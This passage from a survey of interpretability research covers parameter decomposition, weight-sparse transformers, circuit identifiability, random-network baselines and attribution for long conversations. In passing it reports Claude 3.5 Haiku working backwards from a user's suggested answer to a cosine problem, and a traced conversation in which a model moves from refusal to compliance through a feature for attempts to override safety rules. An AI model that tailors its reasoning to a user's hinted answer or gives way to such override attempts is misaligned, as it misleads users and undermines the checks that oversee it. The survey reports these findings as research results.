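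VPD also applies to attention without any change. In the second layer, none of the query or key subcomponents belonged to a single head. One pair directs several heads to recent tokens, and removing its contribution eliminated this attention in all of them. Another pair connected forms of "to be" with an earlier "it", sometimes even when the two were unrelated. The method is limited because it relies on the model using different subcomponents for different inputs. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every token.

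### Six subcomponents or 150?

To explain a single prediction, the researchers kept the subcomponents fixed and searched again for the smallest set that makes one particular token likely. They did this with and without an adversary, and the results were very different:

| | "her" after "The princess lost" | Closing angle bracket after "< u , v" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the original model | 0.586 | 0.547 |
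| Circuit found without an adversary | 6 subcomponents | 14 subcomponents |
| Circuit found with an adversary | 150 subcomponents | 158 subcomponents |

The six subcomponents for "her" form two paths. One starts at "princess" and runs through the first MLP layer. The last attention layer then carries the information that the subject is female to the position of "lost". The other path starts at "lost" and promotes pronouns that could follow a verb. When the researchers removed the final subcomponent of the "princess" path from the original model, the model's top prediction changed to "his".

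On their own, the six subcomponents gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the whole model's 0.586. But when an adversary could switch other subcomponents on, the probability fell below 0.0005. With the 150 subcomponents, it fell only to 0.443. The researchers conclude that the six raise the probability of "her" but don't suppress the computations that would predict something else. They believe the same weakness affects much of the earlier work finding circuits with masks.

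Failing the adversary's test shows that a circuit can look complete only because competing subcomponents are switched off. It doesn't show that the two paths are wrong, since the adversary switches subcomponents partly on in combinations that never occur when the model runs normally. The removal experiment suggests that the "princess" path is real.

The search with an adversary found 160 subcomponents for "The prince lost". These included 95 of the 150 found for the princess prompt, at the same positions. The small circuit for "his" contained fewer subcomponents tied to one gender, and when the researchers ran the princess prompt with that circuit, the model predicted "his". Male pronouns therefore seem to be the default, which the "princess" path overrides.

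The bracket circuit shows how a test without an adversary can miss an entire step. In the original model, removing the needed output subcomponents of the second attention layer at "v" lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. In the 158-subcomponent circuit, removing the same subcomponents left the probability close to 1 as long as everything outside the circuit stayed off. With an adversary, it fell to 0.021. The step matters because the second attention layer receives information about the open bracket that helps the third layer locate an opening bracket. Two MLP subcomponents then select the right type of bracket. Without them, the model gave higher probability to other closing symbols, such as a round bracket.

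These circuits are specific to one prompt, as explaining one decision requires, but each covers one token from a very small model. The researchers described the strongest paths and did not try to understand all 150 subcomponents. They also calculated the connections from gradients, so the graph shows how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on this prompt but not the rule that connects them.

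### Rewriting one piece by hand

If a subcomponent's label is accurate, changing what the subcomponent writes should change the model's behavior in a predictable way. One subcomponent in the third MLP layer is active at the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and rarely anywhere else. The researchers replaced its write vector with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as ":o", a surprised face.

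They compared the manual edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small correction to a weight matrix. With only 10 training examples, LoRA did less damage than the manual edit to the text around emoticons but more damage elsewhere. With 947 examples, it did less damage in both places. The researchers had picked emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal with nothing else. The edit is good evidence that this subcomponent had the right label, but it doesn't show that editing by hand is a better way to change a model.

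*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small hackathon study of the same model, fine-tuned selected subcomponents and got better results after switching to the only one whose label mentioned German and nothing else.

### Larger models

When the researchers announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on LessWrong in May 2026, they called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". A comparison from September suggests that this was optimistic. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models and used the same odd-one-out test. Guessing would give a score of 0.20:

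| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD (their method) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, treated as a way to split weights | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD's subcomponents were unreadable in the two larger models. VPD may work better than this test suggests, because its developers normally decompose all the matrices together and say that applying it to a new model takes extensive tuning. But nobody has shown that it works on a model of useful size.

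ASPD (activation-supported parameter decomposition) learns features and weight pieces at the same time and ties each piece to one feature, so the piece is on whenever that feature is active. Together, the active pieces have to reproduce the weight matrix's output. VPD instead learns mainly from the model's final predictions, and this gets harder in deep models. When Cao and colleagues removed pieces linked to a chosen feature in Qwen3 8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces. For VPD, the figure was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

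ASPD achieves this by dropping two of VPD's four requirements. Its pieces don't have to add up to the original matrix, and the unneeded ones don't have to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding both requirements, with mixed or negative results. But without them, the pieces may reproduce what the matrix does on typical inputs without being its actual parts. ASPD is therefore closer to a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues point out is a special case of ASPD.

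They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for the circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences. One piece in a duplicate-token head and one in an induction head fed an S-inhibition head, consistent with the original study of the circuit. Removing one pair of query and key pieces from the weights largely eliminated that head's characteristic attention pattern. Some pieces were still too general. One responded to any token after a name, although the circuit needs the token after "John". The connection strengths are averages over many texts, so they describe a circuit for the task and don't explain the model's decision on one sentence.

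### Training a model with mostly zero weights

The alternative is to train a new model whose weights are already easy to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels (single entries of the residual stream), which makes it hard for the model to spread a concept over many channels.

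The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node a switch and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or one read from or write to a channel of the stream. Switching a node off replaces its activation with its average over the training data (mean ablation). Wang, Su and colleagues trained similar gates in 2018 for a single input, while here one set of switches covers all the examples of a task.

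In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and each edge is a single weight:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Near the end of the model, one attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key, so later tokens attend to the opening mark.
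3. The head copies the second neuron's signal, which determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The four main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which are in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that researchers could trace such a circuit without first choosing a task.

A circuit for counting nested lists led to a prediction that could be tested without touching the model's internals. In this circuit, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and uses the average to measure depth. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as if it were not nested. The complete model failed this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Someone could have thought to test long lists without the circuit, but the size of the error also followed the activation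 identified in the circuit analysis.

On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient. The researchers studied three circuits by hand, which they chose because they seemed simple, and each took about a day. In circuits for more complex tasks, nodes often had several roles.

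They also call their faithfulness test imperfect because it relies on mean ablation. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, replicates their main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't match the models' true computations. The six subcomponents for "her" have a similar problem, and Khakzar and colleagues raised a similar objection to the 2018 gates.

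The paper's first author, leogao (2025), describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent" in a LessWrong post of the same title. That helps with understanding the model in general. But each circuit is specific to a task with two clear answers, so the method as published can't explain the response to an arbitrary prompt.

Researchers can also test individual weights without first choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. To check the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied in new text, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in Gao and colleagues' sparse model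 had a rule that held up reliably, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary model. Single weights are thus far more readable in sparse models, although most still lack a simple rule.

### What sparse models cost, and whether they explain existing ones

For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be efficient enough to compete with the most capable models.

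They therefore tried to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, small networks that translate between the two models' activations before each attention and MLP block. The sparse model and bridges were trained to reproduce the ordinary model's predictions even if the computation switches from one model to the other partway through.

They tested this on an ordinary four-layer model. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. In another test, they changed a channel that distinguishes "while True", which needs a colon, from "return True", which doesn't. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

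These results show that a channel in the sparse model corresponds to something the ordinary model uses, but not that the ordinary model computes it with the same circuit. The linked model is also a trained stand-in for the original, so using it brings back the problem that studying the weights directly was supposed to avoid. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest training such models only for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, which would take less compute than covering everything a large model does.

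Later models have been larger but less sparse. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million parameters, trained to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. At most 90% of their weights are zero, which leaves around 42 million nonzero. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, sparse models are still difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

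## Is there only one right subnetwork for a decision?

A decision usually has more than one right subnetwork, if a subnetwork only has to pass the common tests to count as right. In networks small enough to search completely, dozens of different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour perfectly. Nobody can search a large language model that way, but researchers have traced one prompt with several kinds of units, so we can compare the results.

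### One question about Dallas

The prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the right next token is "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A language model could do the same, or it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training text.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote the names of capitals, Haiku continued with something that wasn't a capital.

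The most direct test replaced the middle step, Texas, with California. The researchers made a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found features for California in it. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and Haiku's output was "Sacramento". The answer therefore depends on the Texas step. But the test doesn't show how much of the answer normally comes from that step and how much from the shortcut, because a strong enough intervention on one route can override the other.

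Arora and colleagues ran the question through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced its MLP neurons. They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens, which left 257. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those in Haiku's graph. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model answer with the capitals of other states.

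The match between the groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers already knew the groups from Haiku's graph when they chose 23 neurons out of 257. Some labels are also imprecise. According to their descriptions, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. The steering results are more convincing, and one extends beyond this prompt. For most of 50 questions of this type, steering a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

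In Gemma 2 2B, Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to trace the signals that direct attention. The model recognises Dallas as a city from the token itself. Attention heads link "state" to "containing" and "containing" to "Dallas", and another links "capital" to the final word, "is". The MLP block in layer 17 then adds a signal that makes a head in layer 18 look for geographic associations. That head attends to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt, where later parts of the model reinforce it.

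| Model | Units | How the model reaches "Austin" | Test of the Texas step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Transcoder features | From Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" to Austin, plus a shortcut | Replacing Texas with California gave "Sacramento" |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MLP neurons | Groups of neurons for the same steps | Suppressing the Texas neurons gave other state capitals |
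| Gemma 2 2B | Signals between heads and MLP blocks | A head finds "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end | The account has no separate Texas step |

In all three accounts, the model detects the city, detects that the answer should be a capital and combines the two. Only the first two accounts include Texas. Gemma may still use Texas, since ACC++ stops when it reaches an MLP block and would miss a step from Dallas to Texas inside one.

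The comparison is imperfect because each method was applied to a different model, so a difference in results could come from the method or the model. It would be better to trace one model with all three methods. The prompt is convenient for this because it has become a common demonstration. Neuronpedia uses it to show how to steer the groups in a graph, and *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) uses it to show a graph of Qwen3-1.7B that includes attention.

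Haiku's shortcut shows how one decision can have more than one sufficient circuit. If the two-step route and the shortcut could each produce "Austin" alone, a circuit containing only one of them, whichever it was, would pass a test of faithfulness while leaving out part of what the model did.

### Different prompts, different circuits

Circuits also vary between prompts for the same task, as the two clusters for the "Mary and John" sentences in GPT-2 small showed. To compare two circuits, Franco and colleagues list the connections in each, together with the directions those connections use, and calculate the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of distinct items that appear in both circuits. If two circuits have 150 items each and share 100, they have 200 distinct items between them, so the distance is 1 − 100/200 = 0.5.

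Many signals were similar in the two clusters, but those reaching the name mover in layer 9 had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions.

Signals also differ between languages. Franco and colleagues translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced the circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits clustered first by the order of the names and then, within each cluster, by language. Many of the same heads were used across languages, but the signals they received were often language-specific.

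More closely related languages also had more similar circuits. In mGPT, the distance between two languages' circuits correlated with their distance in the language family tree (0.88) and with the difference in their syntax (0.83). In Gemma 2 2B, these correlations were 0.84 and 0.80. However, four languages give only six pairs, and the researchers describe the result as suggestive.

None of this shows that a single decision has several right explanations. Each prompt could have exactly one circuit, and the circuits could differ because the model does something different each time. The harder case is when several circuits pass even though the behaviour, network, units and test are all the same.

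### Every circuit in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They asked whether explanations are identifiable, a term from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate meets the agreed standard.

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. The researchers searched for circuits in this way:

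1. List every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output.
2. Run each one as a network of its own, with everything else removed.
3. Keep those that give the right output every time.
4. For each of these, find every way to label its neurons with logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fits the neurons' activations.

Eighty-five circuits gave perfect results. Each had about 536 possible sets of labels on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

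Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. They took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. They tested each match by activation patching, checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

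These numbers are partly so large because some of the labels barely differ. In one circuit from another XOR network, two neurons in the first hidden layer compute NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). Three of the possible labels for a neuron in the next layer are:

| Inputs | NAND | NOR | Label "NAND or NOR" | Label "copy of NAND" | Label "NAND but not NOR" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
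| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The labels "NAND or NOR" and "copy of NAND" would give different results only if NAND were 0 and NOR were 1, which never happens, so it makes little sense to count them as rival explanations. "NAND but not NOR" is a real alternative. It fits if we count only the highest of the neuron's three activation levels as a 1. Under this label, the neuron already computes XOR.

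The 24 sets of labels for this circuit also differ on the last step. In some, the output neuron copies the answer from this neuron, while in others it reverses the answer of the neuron next to it. These are different mechanisms, and measuring only normal activations can't show which one the network uses. Changing one of the two neurons and watching the output would help.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits per network rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of circuits, up to about four gates. Large language models also have to use the same parts for many tasks, which may limit the number of alternative circuits.

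In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed. But these layers had only three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about transformers. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not occur in language models, but argue that someone would then have to show why it doesn't.

The test was also fairly lenient because it measured faithfulness but not completeness. In the shared network described at the start, where units A and B can each do the job, A alone would pass. Testing completeness too would probably rule out many of the 85 circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving a part out. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

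At least as many circuits give the right output for a single input as give it for every input. A circuit that is right for every input is also right for any one of them, and other circuits may be right only for that one.

### Why nobody can list all the alternatives

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Each can be in or out of a circuit, which gives 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of heads, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Including individual neurons and connections would add many more possible circuits.

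A clever search might not need to check every candidate circuit. But Méloux and colleagues cite work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) on the computational complexity of circuit discovery, and conclude that the difficulty is intrinsic to such questions and may set a fundamental limit. Hardness results usually concern the worst case, so finding one good circuit for a particular prompt can still be easy. A fast method for finding circuits doesn't solve the separate problem of showing that no other good circuit exists.

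Practical methods avoid the full search by scoring parts individually and returning one circuit, but there may be others. As Franco and colleagues note, a later study by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found that the structure of circuits from attribution patching with integrated gradients can vary greatly. Methods that calculate each part's contribution to a normal run, such as RelP, give a definite answer for one prompt, but that answer depends on the researcher's choice of units and on rules such as holding the attention weights constant.

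### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had deliberately tested a very large number of spots without correcting for chance findings, which is a common mistake.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks with random weights. Researchers have found plausible heat maps, readable sparse autoencoder features, circuits and matching algorithms in these networks, even though the networks contain no learned mechanism.

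The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property of the text from a network's activations. The researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. At every layer, the probes did clearly better than guessing. But probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and the probes on the trained model weren't significantly better than those at any layer. For identifying parts of speech, probes on the trained model were significantly better only at the middle layers.

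Random networks can do this because they still pass on information about the words in the text, which a probe can use even if the network does nothing useful with it. A probe that beats guessing therefore shows that the information is present, but testing whether training added anything requires a comparison with random networks.

Training sometimes clearly made a difference. When researchers kept Pythia-160M's trained token embeddings but randomised all the layers after them, probes could still estimate the coordinates of places from the last layer, with an R² of about 0.38. Probes did significantly better on the last layers of the trained model, so it had learned something about geography beyond what was in the embeddings.

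The proposed remedy is to test every explanation against explicit alternatives. One runs the same method on many randomised copies of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (1 + number of copies)

If none of 20 randomised copies does as well, p is 1/21, just under 0.05. Alternatives to randomising everything include randomising a single block, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained version of the model, and each tests something different.

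One could check a circuit this way by searching randomised copies of the network for circuits of the same size and measuring how faithfully each reproduces the output of its own copy. If they are as faithful as the circuit in the trained model, that circuit's faithfulness score is not evidence of a learned mechanism. The paper's experiments don't apply this test to circuits, although it cites earlier work that introduced hypothesis tests for them.

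### Interventions that rule circuits out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. A circuit can fit far better than any circuit in a random network and still be one of several that fit equally well. To narrow them down, the paper recommends testing whether each one also predicts the results of interventions, and it works through a small example.

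In a yes-or-no version of the shared network, units A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Circuits with only A, only B, or both all reproduce the output. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone, because the two units are interchangeable.

Now suppose the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1. The network outputs 1. The circuit with B alone doesn't contain A, so it predicts 0, which is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result.

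This test identifies the units that can affect the output, which aren't always the ones that produced it. In the backup network described at the start, the test would also select both units, although only A contributed to the decision. Setting the units to values between 0 and 1 would tell the two networks apart.

Choosing the right interventions is also easy with only two units. In a large network, backup routes may become active only in certain contexts, and the paper calls finding interventions that reveal these routes an open problem.

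### When two explanations can both be right

One reply to these findings is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. On this pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets people predict and control what it does.

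The same disagreement has come up among interpretability researchers. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that intervening on a chosen direction in a model's activations can switch on a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't normally use. The resulting explanation would misdescribe how the model works. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that people can still use such an explanation to predict and control the model's behaviour. Both points can be true. A dormant pathway may be good enough for steering a model, but it can't explain why the model gave a particular answer, because it played no part in producing it.

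*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a position between the two. It argues that whether an explanation is correct depends on its purpose. But once researchers have decided what the explanation should predict, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, which explanation fits best is an objective question. If several fit equally well, they should report all of them. Someone who believes that a network runs one true algorithm still needs evidence that rules out the other candidates.

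By this standard, two descriptions can both be valid if they predict the same results for the interventions that matter. The circuit with A alone and the circuit with B alone don't meet this standard together, because they predict different results for changing A.

Addition is a less clear case. Attribution graphs for addition contain features that work like entries in a table, such as the one for numbers ending in 6 and 9. But Kantamneni and colleagues present evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others suggest in their joint review that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure like this into separate features.

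If so, both accounts may be correct. Someone who knows about the table entry can correctly predict that changing it will change the last digit of 36 + 59. But they couldn't tell from the entry that the model arranges all numbers in a single shape, which they would need to know to understand how the model adds numbers in general.

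## Can the method explain a long answer, or the whole network?

An attribution graph explains why a model chose one token. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, it makes 2,000 such choices, each with its own graph. Each token also becomes input for the tokens after it, so a graph for the final answer can lead back to something the model wrote earlier without showing why the model wrote it.

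This would have been a problem in the cosine example, where Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the user's suggested answer. A graph for the final 4 could correctly trace it to the 0.8 that Haiku had written and the multiplication by 5. But the user's suggestion had influenced Haiku's choice of 0.8, and that influence appears only in the graph for that earlier token.

### Following influence through the text

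One response is to ask which pieces of text influenced which, leaving aside the model's internals. Even this is hard for long answers because, as Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, the computation grows with the length of the answer times the length of the context, and the model's own reasoning gets credit that belongs to the prompt. Their method scores a whole span of tokens at once, which cuts the time from hours to seconds.

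Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass the credit back to the prompt through the generated text. Despite the title, the nodes of their graphs are tokens or sentences, not parts of the model. They build a graph in three steps:

1. For each token or sentence the model wrote, score the influence of everything before it, using any existing attribution method.
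2. Set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that they add up to 1.
3. Multiply the shares along every path back to the prompt, and add up the paths.

The last step uses the same matrix series as the influence scores in an ordinary attribution graph. Suppose a prompt contains three facts: Ann has 3 apples, Bob gives her 4, and she eats 2. The model writes "3 + 4 = 7" and then "7 − 2 = 5". The first line gets half its influence from each of the first two facts, and the second gets 60% from the first line and 40% from the third fact. A method that counts only the prompt's direct influence would credit the answer entirely to the third fact. Following the paths through the first line as well gives the first two facts 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% each and the third 40%.

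Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, using models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the fraction of relevant sentences that received between 50% and 150% of an equal share of the credit. When the scores came from blanking out one sentence at a time, following the paths raised this fraction from 0.26 to 0.44 in Llama 3 8B. It helped in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scoring method, but the best result was only 0.64. In a second test, they deleted the prompt's sentences in order of their scores. The probability of the original output fell faster with the path-based scores in every comparison.

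Step 2 discards negative influence because keeping it made the totals unstable, so the graph can't show that a sentence made the answer less likely. More importantly, Walker and Ewetz don't present the graph as an account of the model's internal computation. In the apple problem, it could show that the 7 came from the first two facts, but not how the model added 3 and 4.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) also treat the model as a black box in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The number of runs their method needs is proportional to the number of reasoning steps. They found clear differences across models and subjects in how the steps depend on one another.

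### One graph for a whole conversation

Other researchers still use the internal features but build each graph for a larger piece of text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph of transcoder features for each reasoning step. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and combines the results into one graph for each sentence. With either method, a long answer still produces many graphs.

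In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) build one graph for an entire conversation. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and train a sparse autoencoder on these averages. Averaging mostly cancels out details that vary from token to token but keeps a topic or tone that persists through the message. For example, a model wrongly replied that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. An ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged autoencoder had a feature for wrong answers to this kind of puzzle.

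The graphs also become much smaller. The researchers trained autoencoders for four layers of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with 128 active features each. A conversation with 10 turns and 250 tokens gives about 10 × 4 × 128 = 5,120 nodes, compared with 128,000 if every token has its own. The edge from feature A in one turn to feature B in another is

edge(A → B) = a(A) × average of d(A) · g(t), over all tokens t in A's turn

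Here a(A) is the activation of A, d(A) is its direction, and g(t) is the gradient of B's average input with respect to the residual stream at token t.

To test the graphs, Der and colleagues had Claude write a 12-paragraph system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each paragraph gave a different instruction. They asked eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph, and measured how much of the system prompt's total influence on the output came from that paragraph. For comparison, they used a neutral request to write a few sentences to the reader.

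| Question | Target paragraph | Share with neutral request | Share with question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's name and creator | Identity | 20.2% | 22.0% |
| A user feeling hopeless | Crisis hotline | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| 347 multiplied by 28 | Mathematics | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| The coming election | Politics | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| The Olympics in August 2025 | Knowledge cutoff | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| A carbonara recipe | Cooking | 9.1% | 9.6% |
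| A sonnet about the sea | Poetry | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Fish near coral reefs | Marine biology | 13.8% | 14.1% |

The target paragraph's share rose every time, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. An equal split among 12 paragraphs would give each 8.3%, and four of the eight targets stayed below that even when the question was about them. Someone who saw only the graph for the multiplication question would have little reason to pick out the paragraph on mathematics. The increase is visible only in comparison with the neutral request, so the test again needs a contrast prompt, which attribution graphs had made unnecessary. Features from single tokens gave almost the same increases, so averaging made the graph smaller but not more precise.

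The researchers also traced a real 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. Pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300, and the researchers picked the main chain by hand. It ran from features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns, through a feature for attempts to override safety rules, to a feature for repetitive text. With token-level features, the same trace led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The first chain makes far more sense, but it comes from one conversation that the researchers selected.

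In a broader check on 300 conversations, Der and colleagues changed each source feature slightly and compared the effect on the target with the strength of the edge. Nearly all effects had the predicted sign, as expected for small changes when the edges come from gradients. The predicted sizes were less accurate for turn-averaged features than for token-level ones, and they became less accurate as conversations grew from two turns to six, which is a drawback for a method intended for long conversations. Turn-averaged features also had the lowest graph completeness and replacement scores. A nested autoencoder, which learns features for whole turns and single tokens together, had the best scores.

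Averaging may still be worth the lost detail when searching long transcripts. Anthropic notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which reflect only syntax or wording. But an average doesn't record the order of events within a message, so it can't show where in a long answer the model reached its decision.

### Connections that hold for every prompt

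Explaining more prompts, or longer ones, still doesn't give an account of the network as a whole. For that, one would want connections that are the same on every prompt. Transcoders seem to offer them. Part of the virtual weight between two features runs through attention heads and changes with the attention patterns. The rest runs straight along the residual stream and depends only on the trained vectors:

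V(s, t) = (sum of the decoder vectors of s for all layers before t) · (encoder vector of t)

In principle, computing these numbers once would give a wiring diagram of the replacement model. With 30 million features, the diagram would contain hundreds of trillions of connections, and many of the strongest would be meaningless.

The reason is interference. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. Suppose the stream had two dimensions and three features wrote to it in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are as far apart as possible. The dot product of any two is still about −0.5. If later features read along the same directions, each earlier feature has a sizeable weight to two unrelated later features, even if the concepts never occur together. When the developers of attribution graphs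 listed the strongest virtual weights of an 18L feature that promotes names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

One remedy is to study a narrow subject, so that most unrelated features drop out. For two-digit addition, the developers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For ordinary text, they corrected each weight by how often the two features are active together:

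corrected weight = V(s, t) × (average of a(s) · a(t)) / (average of a(t))

The averages are over many tokens of text. The fraction is roughly how active the source is when the target is active. A weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0. A weight of 0.2 becomes 2 if the source typically has an activation of 10 when the target is active.

After this correction, many more of the game feature's strongest connections were understandable. But as the second case shows, frequent co-occurrence can make a tiny weight look important. A bigger problem is that the correction deletes the connection when one feature reliably switches another off, because the two are never active together. In Haiku, the features for known answers suppress the "can't answer" features in this way, so a diagram built with this correction could omit the connection that explains why the model answers.

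### Which weights matter?

Interference was only a suspected cause of these odd connections until Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured it in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They studied a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder for its MLP and wrote out all 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

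For example, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by adding "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. So whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse.

The researchers gave each weight two scores:

- Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the model's predictions, measured as an estimate of the KL divergence that removing it would cause.
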